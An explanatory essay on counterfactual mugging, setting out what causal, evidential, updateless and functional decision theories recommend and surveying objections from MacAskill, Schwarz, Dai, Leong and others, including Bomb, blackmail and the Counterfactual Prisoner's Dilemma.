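# Objections to updateless decision theory and to paying in counterfactual mugging

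## What is counterfactual mugging, and why do updateless theories say to pay?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. A predictor with an excellent record asks you for $100 because a coin landed tails. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Under the two best-known theories of rational choice, you should keep your $100, but under a newer family of theories, which their supporters call updateless, you should pay. Academic philosophers have objected to the advice to pay, as has the person who devised the first updateless theory.

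### The problem and the sums

Nesov calls the predictor Omega. It tosses a fair coin. If you lose the toss, Omega asks you for $100. If you win, Omega works out whether you would have paid had it asked, and gives you $10,000 if so and nothing otherwise. You know that Omega tells the truth.

Nesov's other conditions rule out the easy reasons for paying. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have promised or signed a contract to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot get you a better result next time, and your answer changes nothing else in the world. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random event happens in its own branch of reality, so you might pay for the sake of the branch where the coin landed in your favor. Nesov's postscript therefore assumes a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in nearly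 every branch, so that you receive the $10,000 in almost no branch.

Most of the dispute is over which of two correct sums you should act on. Your prior is the set of probabilities you assign before you take in some piece of evidence, here the result of the toss. By the prior, each outcome has a probability of one half, and the two courses are worth:

Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing: $0

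Now suppose you update, meaning you revise the probabilities based on the evidence and use the revised ones to choose. The losing outcome then has probability 1 and the winning outcome has probability 0, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

Omega does not have to be perfect for this conflict to arise. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, whether you would pay or refuse. Then, by the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × p × $10,000 − $50 and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000, so paying is worth more when p is above 50.5%. The objection that nobody could predict people flawlessly therefore has little force, since a predictor slightly better than chance is enough.

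### What four decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much you value a result, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the mugging, dollars can stand for utility. The coin has already landed when Omega asks, so paying would only cause you to lose $100. A CDT agent therefore refuses.

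Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it, whether or not the act causes the good result. Newcomb's problem is the standard case for telling EDT and CDT apart. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a predictor is right 99% of the time. One box holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. The EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because her expected payoff is $990,000 conditional on taking it alone and $11,000 conditional on taking both. The CDT agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed. In counterfactual mugging, the EDT agent refuses to pay Omega, as the CDT agent does. Paying would be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded her if she had won, but she already knows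 that she lost, and conditional on that, paying leaves her $100 poorer.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and keeps following that policy after learning more. In counterfactual mugging, the agent only has a decision to make if it is asked to pay, so it compares two policies, paying when asked and refusing. Under the prior, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher, so the UDT agent pays.

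Dai reaches this conclusion by treating the agent as a program that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns a choice. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, or some prediction of it, at various points, so the agent's choice of output settles what happens at all of them. In Dai's model of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If the program would pay after losing, the agent ends with $0 when it loses and $10,100 when it wins, an average of $5,050. If the program would refuse, the agent ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Dai adds that choosing "pay" must make a prediction of "pay" sufficiently more likely, and with these stakes one percentage point is enough.

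In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) gives a reason to care about a point in the program that you know you are not at. The reason comes from the view that there is no difference in principle between you and an automaton that works the same way. On that view, Omega's model of you is a second place where you make the same choice on the same information. Saying "yes" costs $100 in one place and earns $10,000 in the other. Someone who rejects this view can still follow UDT, but will want another reason to.

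Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and count ordinary causal dependence as a special case.

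Their paper does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but a verdict follows from the way an FDT agent treats observations. Write V for utility, a for the act, x for what the agent has observed, and do(…) for setting something and changing only what depends on it. The three theories then tell the agent to maximise:

EDT: E(V | act = a, observation = x)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(output of my procedure on x = a))

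EDT and CDT condition on the observation, ruling out everything that conflicts with it. FDT uses the observation only to identify which output the agent is setting, in this case the output for "the coin came up losing". The $100 and Omega's prediction both depend on that output, but the coin does not, so its probability stays at one half. The FDT agent therefore calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from paying, and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in a blackmail case. Their agent can refuse the blackmailer even when she holds the letter and knows that he mispredicted her, because agents who refuse seldom receive such letters.

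The argument for paying requires both that Omega's prediction depends on your choice and that you should not update on the toss. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory includes only the first idea. Its agent asks what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, and according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, it does not pay.

### How an updateless agent learns

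The word "updateless" suggests an agent that ignores evidence, and William MacAskill reads the idea that way in an example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In the example, your prior is that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you then taste both and find that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that if you chose by your prior, you would have to take the avocado, which he considers absurd.

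Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories, replied under the essay that the example misapplies the prior, which should be used to evaluate policies, including "take whichever I turn out to like." If the prior gave you a 70% chance of preferring avocado, always taking avocado would get you the better sandwich 70% of the time, while tasting before you choose would get it every time. So even judged by the prior, you should choose based on taste. I think this fully answers the sandwich objection.

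McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the procedure out formally. For every policy f, compute

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. Call the best policy f*. Only then look at the observation X, and do what f* gives for X. Evidence enters at the last step, where it selects the action. It never changes the scores.

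Choosing a policy by the prior often leads to the same actions as updating. This happens when what you do after observing x affects your utility only in the cases where you observe x. The value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, and you maximize the sum by maximizing each term, which is what an updating agent does. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The best policy by the prior is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers.

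In counterfactual mugging, the terms for the two outcomes are not independent, because what you receive after the winning outcome depends on what your policy has you do after the losing one. The disagreement comes entirely from this dependence, which requires a predictor, a copy of you or something similar.

The $4,950 also depends on what else the prior contains. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If your prior gives probability q to meeting the rival and 1 − q to meeting Omega, paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000. Refusing is therefore worth more once q passes about 33%. An updateless agent pays in Nesov's problem because it calculates expected value from a prior in which only Omega's game is on offer.

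### What is agreed, and what the critics dispute

Both sides agree that you should accept a way of binding yourself to pay, leaving no later decision to make, if it is offered before the toss and before Omega has made any prediction. The reason does not depend on updateless theory. In Nesov's example, you sign a contract under which you forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse Omega. After the losing outcome, paying would cost you $100 and refusing would cost you $1,000, so even a CDT agent would pay. Omega can foresee that, so signing causes Omega to predict that you will pay. A CDT agent who knew what was coming would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract.

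CDT and EDT agents would agree to pay if asked beforehand but refuse when the moment comes, a pattern that the *Updateless Decision Theory* entry calls dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging places the dispute entirely in cases where you never committed. An argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make about a variant of Newcomb's problem covers these cases: if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had committed. Their opponents agree that committing is rational but deny that this makes it rational to act as though you had committed, because a commitment made early enough changes what Omega predicts, while paying after the coin has landed only loses you money.

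The objections have different targets. Someone can reject the case for paying Omega but accept updateless reasoning everywhere else, or be willing to pay but doubt that an agent should always choose by an old prior. FDT faces a separate difficulty because it requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one, and there is no settled account of how to do that. Demski points out that UDT can avoid this difficulty in simple one-player games by listing the policies and scoring each by the prior. Refuting FDT's account of prediction would therefore leave much of the case for paying intact.

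Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that how you came to face a choice is irrelevant to what you should now choose, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain the impossible suppositions their theory relies on. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory (FDT) violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of what each option yields should take the best one. In his example, Bomb, the FDT agent knowingly burns to death to save $100. Dai, the author of UDT, objects that it does not suit people with indexical values, which are preferences that depend on which person or copy one is. Martín Soto argues that an agent who holds to its prior gives up the benefits of learning, including learning about mathematics, since Omega could stake the money on a digit of pi instead of a coin. Chris Leong argues that the usual case for paying is circular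 because the average of $4,950 includes the winning outcome, and the dispute is about whether that outcome should still count.

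## Why pay once you know the coin has gone against you?

Chris Leong asked this question on LessWrong in December 2019, leaning towards paying but wanting a reason for it. Someone who refuses would have missed out on $10,000 had the coin landed the other way, but they know it didn't. Those who would pay argue that a decision should take account of the winning outcome even after you have ruled it out, because people who decide this way do better on average, by $4,950. Repeating that figure doesn't answer the question, because the average gives half its weight to the winning outcome, which is justified only if a decision should still take account of it.

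Running the game for real would not settle whether to pay. When a commenter suggested asking which procedure wins, Leong replied that an experimenter would first have to choose whether to count everyone for whom Omega tosses a coin or only those who lose the toss. Payers come out ahead in the first group and $100 behind in the second, so that choice determines which procedure wins.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, someone who never committed to taking only the opaque box can still do so and find the million inside, because a good predictor foresaw the choice. They get the benefit of a commitment they never made. In counterfactual mugging, if you act as though you had committed to paying after the coin has gone against you, you lose $100 and gain nothing.

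The argument for refusing to pay is open to the same charge of circularity. Abram Demski pointed out in reply that judging the choice by the losing outcome alone assumes you should update. Leong admitted to having no first-principles argument for updating, and treated it as the default most people start from. Neither calculation can be used to justify itself, so a payer who wants to persuade an updating agent needs another reason.

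One such reason is doubt about which view is right. Suppose you give probability r to the case for paying being right, and value a dollar equally on both views. Paying is then worth r × $4,950 − (1 − r) × $100, which is positive once r passes about 2%. Leong gives about the same figure, one chance in fifty, and accepts it as a good reason to hand over the money in real life, but this reasoning doesn't establish whether the case for paying is right.

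### Judging the problem in advance

Demski answered that people who discuss counterfactual mugging are already thinking ahead. On this view, decision theory is meant to guide your future self's choices, and no coin has landed while you are working out the theory. Both outcomes are still possible, so the right measure is the average over them. It counts against a decision procedure if it would want to commit to one act but would later prefer another. Demski added that the problem's description includes both outcomes. Without the winning one, it would be a different problem, in which a stranger asks you for $100 out of the blue.

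Leong accepted this for future muggings, where nobody disputed the value of committing. But we can just as easily imagine a mugging happening now, to someone who had no time to commit, and defining decision theory as advice for later only settles the question by definition. The description requires only that the coin could have landed the other way.

Leong also considered a version with higher stakes, in which the loser must give up a hand and Omega would have saved the winner's life, and asked why you should lose a hand over a commitment that you would have made but did not. Demski replied that people do recognise bargains of this kind. If you know that someone would risk great harm to save your life, trusting you to do the same, you might sacrifice a hand to save theirs because it could have been your life at stake. This reasoning may well move a decent person, but Leong answered that it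 does not work on someone who is selfish about outcomes that never happened.

Demski conceded a good deal about the single case. Demski argued that agents have to learn how to reason, and that one that refuses a few muggings before it starts paying has made a finite number of mistakes. An agent that has learned nothing could reasonably do anything, as long as it does not go on refusing forever. Leong remarked that for a person who meets Omega once, this sounds a lot like permission to refuse. Demski's argument gives anyone who has heard of the problem a reason to become a payer before the next toss. It does not apply to someone who first hears of the game from Omega after losing, which is how Nesov set up the problem.

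### Keeping a commitment you never made

Another answer is that you should pay out of loyalty to the commitment you would have made. *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz, 2022) weakens this answer by distinguishing between deciding on an act and being bound to it. To bind yourself to an act is to turn your future self into an automaton that is sure to perform it. Schwarz grants, at least for argument's sake, that ideally rational agents can do this, and that they would bind themselves to taking only the opaque box if they knew of the game before the prediction. When the time came, they would take one box because they were executing a plan, with no decision left to make. On Schwarz's view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent may end up doing so.

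The same holds for Omega's $100. An agent that irrevocably committed itself to paying before the toss hands over the money automatically, so its payment is no evidence that an agent that can still choose should pay.

You might bind yourself in advance against problems you have never heard of. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends it for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz suggests that FDT and some similar theories arise from generalising the idea in two steps. First you resolve to act blindly as successful agents act, then you drop the blindness and call the acts rational choices. Schwarz doubts even the first step, since you cannot know in advance whether the predictors you meet will reward or penalise that disposition.

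A proposal from July 2026 accepts that binding yourself to an act is different from deciding to do it, and would study binding separately, as "commitment theory". Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, while commitment theory would cover how we should make our future selves act irrationally. The proposal centers on a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. An agent that makes this commitment acts as an updateless agent would, without having to believe that the acts are rational. It keeps the commitment out of loyalty to its past self. People already use the same mechanism when they resolve at night to get up early, and it sometimes works.

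One illustration of the proposal is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues you from the desert only after predicting that you will pay $1,000 in town. At the cash machine you would love to keep the money, but you pay because you made the general commitment before your trip. This is a believable account of how a person might come to pay, and CDT itself can recommend making the commitment. But it doesn't cover someone who never made the commitment and so has none to break. Appealing to what that person's past self would have wanted, had it considered the matter, just repeats the argument from the average payoff.

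Even a general commitment doesn't cover every case. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that it covers only what you would have endorsed when you made it. If you already knew then that Omega's coin had gone against you, you had no reason to include that coin. For a CDT agent, the commitment must also come before Omega's prediction, because otherwise it can't affect the prediction. According to the commitment-theory proposal, this timing requirement matters little for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail.

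### Would a rational agent rewrite itself?

Demski also argued that a highly capable agent that could alter its own reasoning would turn itself into a payer, so anyone who wants to understand or imitate such agents should study payers. Martín Soto makes a related complaint about CDT and EDT agents, which change their minds about paying. Soto calls this dynamic instability and objects to it because earlier and later versions of the agent seem to work against each other.

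Sylvester Kollin objected that an updating agent need not be inconsistent. The standard philosophical theory of planning over time is sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will later do and choose the best plan that you would actually carry out. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay, and it later refuses as planned. If inconsistency means making a plan and then failing to follow it, this agent is consistent.

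It will still sign a contract like Nesov's if someone offers one before the toss, but where nobody does, it gets nothing.

Wei Dai replied by proposing a different test, self-endorsement, which an agent passes if it would keep its own decision theory when free to switch to any other. The sophisticated agent seemingly would fail, since before the toss it would turn itself into a payer. Kollin answered that philosophers have studied much the same property, which they call self-recommendation, and agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, though that may depend on how one interprets the theory. Soto then explained that "stable" had meant "never in need of commitments". Kollin thought this sounded a bit question-begging and asked whether such instability is a fault at all.

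I think Kollin's doubt is worth pressing, because the result of Dai's test depends on when you apply it. Before the toss, an updating agent would choose to become a payer. After losing the toss, it would choose a theory on which it pays in every later mugging but refuses in this one. So the test, like Demski's first argument, supports being a payer from now on.

The LessWrong user cousin_it tried to show the payer's advantage without any averaging. Suppose you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss, and you stake $5,050 on the losing outcome. A payer then gets:

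Losing outcome: $5,050 − $100 = $4,950

Winning outcome: $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950

A refuser who does not bet gets $0 either way. If the refuser bets, the payer can always choose a stake that leaves the payer exactly $4,950 ahead of the refuser in both outcomes. Leong replied that anyone able to bet before the toss knows about the game and could have committed to paying instead. The guaranteed gain depends on advance notice of the game, which you do not get in Nesov's problem.

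### Is the other outcome real?

Modal realism, the view David Lewis defended, holds that every possible world exists just as ours does. If so, somewhere a person like you has won the toss and receives $10,000 if you are a payer. Nesov's deterministic coin rules out an appeal to quantum branches, but not to this person, because the coin lands the other way in a possible world with slightly different starting conditions. The winning outcome now belongs in the expected value calculation because someone actually experiences it, so the argument is no longer circular. Dai has said that not updating on ordinary observations fits modal realism very well.

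Leong questioned whether alternative outcomes are part of the world or only part of how we think about it, and why you must care about them even if they are real. We can imagine an agent that doesn't care about them, just as we can imagine one that enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer. So even if the person in the other outcome exists, it doesn't follow that you must care about them, and the expected value of paying is $4,950 only if you care about that person exactly as much as about yourself.

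Some defenders of updateless theories say these theories need no metaphysics, because an agent can call an act good for belonging to the strategy with the best results, regardless of what exists. But "best" here means best according to the prior, so Leong's question still applies.

A more modest argument is that you might be a simulation Omega is running to predict what you will do, in which case your paying would earn the real you $10,000. If you give this probability s, paying is worth s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100, which is positive once s passes about 1%. An updating agent can accept this reasoning, since it only doubts whether it really lost. But *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that the argument gives up the assumption that Omega is honest, because Omega would be telling the simulated you about a loss that had not happened. The argument also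 applies only to predictors that simulate you in enough detail to leave you unsure whether you are the simulation. If Omega instead judged you from your past conduct and was right 60% of the time, you would have no reason to think you were simulated, yet UDT would still have you pay.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Within days of asking the question, Leong had an answer that looked better than any of these. Leong and cousin_it had each arrived at it independently. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

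| Policy | You receive if heads | You receive if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Here the two players are you after heads and you after tails. If you treat what you would have done on tails as fixed, refusing on heads always leaves you $100 better off, and the same is true with heads and tails swapped. Whichever way the coin lands, someone who reasons like this gets nothing, while someone who pays gets $9,900.

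Leong argued against the principle that whatever you know before you choose must hold in every possibility you compare. This principle is the natural defence of refusing to pay Omega, since it tells you to ignore anything that depends on the coin having landed the other way. In the new case, an agent that follows the principle does worse even if it cares only about the money it actually gets. The payer's advantage there doesn't depend on averaging, a warning or concern for other worlds. Leong concluded that we should evaluate whole policies rather than single acts, and that making an exception only for cases like this one would be unprincipled.

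A commenter objected that this argument does not carry over to the original case. In the dilemma, you pay because your disposition to pay brings you $10,000 in the actual outcome. In counterfactual mugging, paying brings you nothing there, so you can consistently pay in the dilemma and refuse in the mugging. Leong agreed that paying in the dilemma does not commit you to paying in the mugging, but argued that the case for paying was much stronger once its main obstacle had been removed.

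In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes all-upside cases, where being updateless gets you a better result in the situation you are in, from mixed-upside cases, where the benefit may go to another possible self. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* classifies Nesov's problem as mixed-upside. Demski suggests that all-upside updatelessness is roughly what we want from a theory. An updating agent could accept that and still refuse to pay Omega.

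It is also doubtful that the dilemma requires you to be updateless. Leong extended the case in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020), and a commenter there pointed out that an EDT agent can collect the $9,900 too, if it believes that what it does on heads is well correlated with what it would do on tails. Let c be the probability that you would act the same way after the other result. For an EDT agent that has seen the coin:

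Paying: c × $10,000 − $100

Refusing: (1 − c) × $10,000

Paying is better when c is above 50.5%. This agent has updated on the toss and counts only money in the actual outcome. It considers the other result because what Omega hands over depends on a prediction about that result. Leong replied, "Point noted".

Leong has tried to remove the correlation between the agent's two choices. They follow different observations, so we could treat them as independent. We could also make the case asymmetric by having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that an agent that knew it would pay $100 could not simply infer that it would pay $200. But the two requests differ little compared with the $10,000 at stake, and an EDT agent asked for the $200 needs c to be above only 51%. The commenter who objected earlier compared the coin to the wall color when two copies of one agent play a prisoner's dilemma in separate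 rooms. We still expect the copies to act alike if one room is green and the other blue.

The 2020 extension replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi. Leong argues that this version still works even though the digit could not have been different, because in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed differently either. In both versions, Omega can predict how you would respond to being told the other result, even if that result is impossible, and the payoffs are the same.

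In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Leong replaces the reward with a threat. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and does $1 million of damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused. Leong aims to show the harm in no longer caring about worlds where you observed a different result. Someone who doesn't care about those worlds would accept $1 million of damage there to save $1 here. They would refuse whichever way the coin landed, and so lose $1 million either way.

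One commenter refused to pay, arguing that the self who might suffer did not exist. Another replied that Omega would have foreseen this refusal and would punish the commenter in reality. A third pointed out that Omega is now extorting money, whereas before it offered a bribe, a difference that matters to people who refuse to give in to threats in order to discourage them. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever know, that you cannot deter Omega and that it will never do this again. The new version makes the loss more vivid, but the EDT agent still avoids it, and now needs c to be only slightly above one half.

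You could care about the other outcome, but less than about the actual one. A commenter sketched something like this position, though Leong saw no obvious middle ground between ignoring the other outcome and giving it full weight. If the actual outcome has weight 1 and the other has weight w, you pay in Nesov's problem whenever w × $10,000 is more than $100, which means w is above 1%. If the prize were $101, an updateless agent would still pay, but you would need w to be above 99%. Even if we grant Leong that the two choices are independent, the dilemma shows only that w should not be zero.

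## Can it be rational to choose an option you know is worse?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill defends Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that you should take the best option when you are certain what each would give you. He argues that expected utility is for handling uncertainty, and you have none when you know the payoffs. After losing Omega's toss, you know that paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing, so by this principle you should refuse and give no weight to the outcome that did not happen.

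A Bayesian might object that nobody is completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

Several commenters thought the principle itself was mistaken. It also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once you are safely in town, so a driver who can tell you won't pay will leave you in the desert. One commenter doubted that anyone who followed the principle could make a credible promise.

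### Bomb

MacAskill's main case for the principle is an example called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and nothing there otherwise. The predictor had a one in a trillion trillion chance of error, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

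CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its procedure were to output Left, the simulation would have done so too, and the box would be empty. MacAskill finds this recommendation less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

Abram Demski replied that taking Left is the best policy by the prior. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. The expected losses are:

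Taking Left: D ÷ 10^24

Taking Right: about $100

Left is therefore better unless D is more than about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of death. Someone who thinks no saving could justify any chance of burning should take Right, which is also what UDT recommends for them, because the theory doesn't specify what to value.

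Demski compares the critics to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, whose bet is over, you can still take Right. Even a CDT agent would commit to taking Left before the prediction if it could, so the dispute is again about whether to follow the policy afterwards.

Demski also replies that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that process. In Bomb, the process nearly always leaves the Left box empty for people who would take it. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in one box and a $100 fee on the other, FDT would recommend paying the fee. CDT and EDT treat the two descriptions as the same problem because the descriptions differ only in how you came to face the choice.

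The horror of the example may also mislead us. One commenter imagined a button that gives you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press it, for reasons unrelated to FDT. If the bomb is replaced with a $1,000 fine, as the commenter suggested, taking Left is the better policy when the predictor errs less than about one time in ten. Guaranteed Payoffs still requires Right, but taking Left now seems no stranger than paying Omega. So you can be sure that nobody should burn to death for $100 and still be unsure about the mugging. The mugging is also harder to dismiss as a rare accident, since half of all payers lose the toss.

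Vaniver, another commenter, offered a gentler counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, it pays only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth 50 cents on average. If you then lose, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should back out. Most people would feel that they ought to pay, but surely that is partly because they accepted the bet, which nobody does in Nesov's problem. Vaniver admitted that we still need a more compelling justification for moving from considering only what your act causes to considering everything connected with it.

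### Caring which copy is you

Wei Dai thinks that one version of Bomb counts against UDT, at least as a theory for humans. In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Dai pointed out that the example does not specify what the simulated you sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left, so if you see a bomb, the predictor has made its rare mistake. What you do on seeing a bomb did not influence the prediction, so UDT recommends Right in this version.

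Now suppose the simulated you sees a bomb. You can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you should take Right. If you are the simulation, your choice doesn't matter to you, because the simulation will end as soon as you choose. If you are real, Left will burn you.

A UDT agent cannot reason this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person the agent is. The selfish person has indexical values, which depend on which person they are. A UDT agent takes Left even if it might be the simulation, because taking Left saves the real person $100. Dai later added that a UDT agent can value some copies more than others, but cannot change those weights based on what it observes.

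A commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to taking Left before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined the person answering that they had not done so and still had selfish values. Dai did not know how to reply, except perhaps that such values are somehow wrong. The commenter then proposed a utility function that counts only the copies who saw the bomb without having bound themselves, which makes UDT recommend Right. But Dai thought that adopting this function would make you selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that you might reasonably hesitate to adopt it.

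The first puzzle in Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) is a general form of this problem. Indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would change them if it could. Before you open your eyes, you care about all the people you might turn out to be, but afterwards you care about only one of them, which your earlier self would have prevented if possible. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, but humans seem to have them. Dai doesn't think humans can simply use CDT, since a CDT agent that could modify itself would stop using it. Dai saw less of a problem for AI systems in 2019, because there seems to be no good reason to build them with selfish values.

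One reply is that indexical values are like the impatience of someone who plans to save and then spends the money on payday. On this view, people may well have such values, but a rational agent would get its different selves to agree.

In counterfactual mugging, the other self belongs to an outcome that did not happen. You can not care about that outcome without being selfish. Suppose you would give any winnings to charity. If you lose the coin toss, paying Omega takes $100 from real people, and nobody receives the $10,000. An altruist who cares only about what actually happens will refuse.

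Dai finds this kind of altruism counterintuitive. Why would your earlier self want to overrule your later self, who knows more about the real world, if only the real world matters? I think CDT has a good answer. Only the earlier self can influence Omega's prediction, so your two selves can want the same thing and still act differently.

### Blackmail and Procreation

Wolfgang Schwarz tests FDT on a case of blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you know you will never face a similar choice again. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you already face the threat and can't choose not to have received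 it.

Schwarz admits that this is a weak objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Some defenders of FDT reply that you might not be the real victim, but a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz answers that we know we are real. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), adds that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows they are not the simulation. And a selfish simulation would have no reason to help the real person anyway. This is close to Dai's point about indexical values.

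A defence of FDT from July 2026 compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's files only after predicting that the company will pay $100 to get them back. A company that never pays is almost always left alone, but it loses its files if the criminal wrongly predicts that it will pay. The defence accepts that loss as part of following a good policy, and its author doubts that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the single case. Refusing to pay looks sensible in this comparison, but real companies also refuse in order to discourage the next attack, and MacAskill's and Schwarz's examples remove that reason by ruling out any next time.

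In Schwarz's other example, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children. You know they would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent reasons that it already exists, so it has no children.

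One defender of FDT considers this unfair, because the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If fathers and children always followed the same theory, few CDT agents would be born.

That reply doesn't work against a case from Bentham's Bulldog. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. The FDT agent, once woken, goes on to cut off its leg. The case doesn't depend on anyone's father, and the predictor responds only to what you would do. Of every 1,000 people who would cut, 999 wake up and later lose a leg, while only one of every 1,000 who would refuse wakes up, keeping both legs. Those who would cut do better if you count everyone who was asleep, but worse if you count only people who are awake and deciding.

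### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly because agents who follow it get more utility. MacAskill finds that they measure this in several ways, including what an agent gains over its life, what it would gain on average if it faced one problem repeatedly, and what it would gain in possible worlds other than its own.

The most common measure in their paper is lifetime utility, and by that measure the best theory depends on the world you live in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would do better with another theory. In practice, you would do best with rough rules of thumb, because nobody can do the calculations these theories require. MacAskill adds that a good way of making decisions is different from a standard for judging them. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but you play by rules such as not bringing your queen out too early. CDT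 and EDT are standards for judging acts, so showing that people do well by following FDT would not refute them.

Demski gives a more definite measure, by which the best theory has the highest expected utility under the problem's prior. MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper doesn't mention this measure.

Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents usually do better on that test, since someone who already faces the blackmailer does better by paying $1. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, because fewer of them receive threats, and admits having no proof that either test is better.

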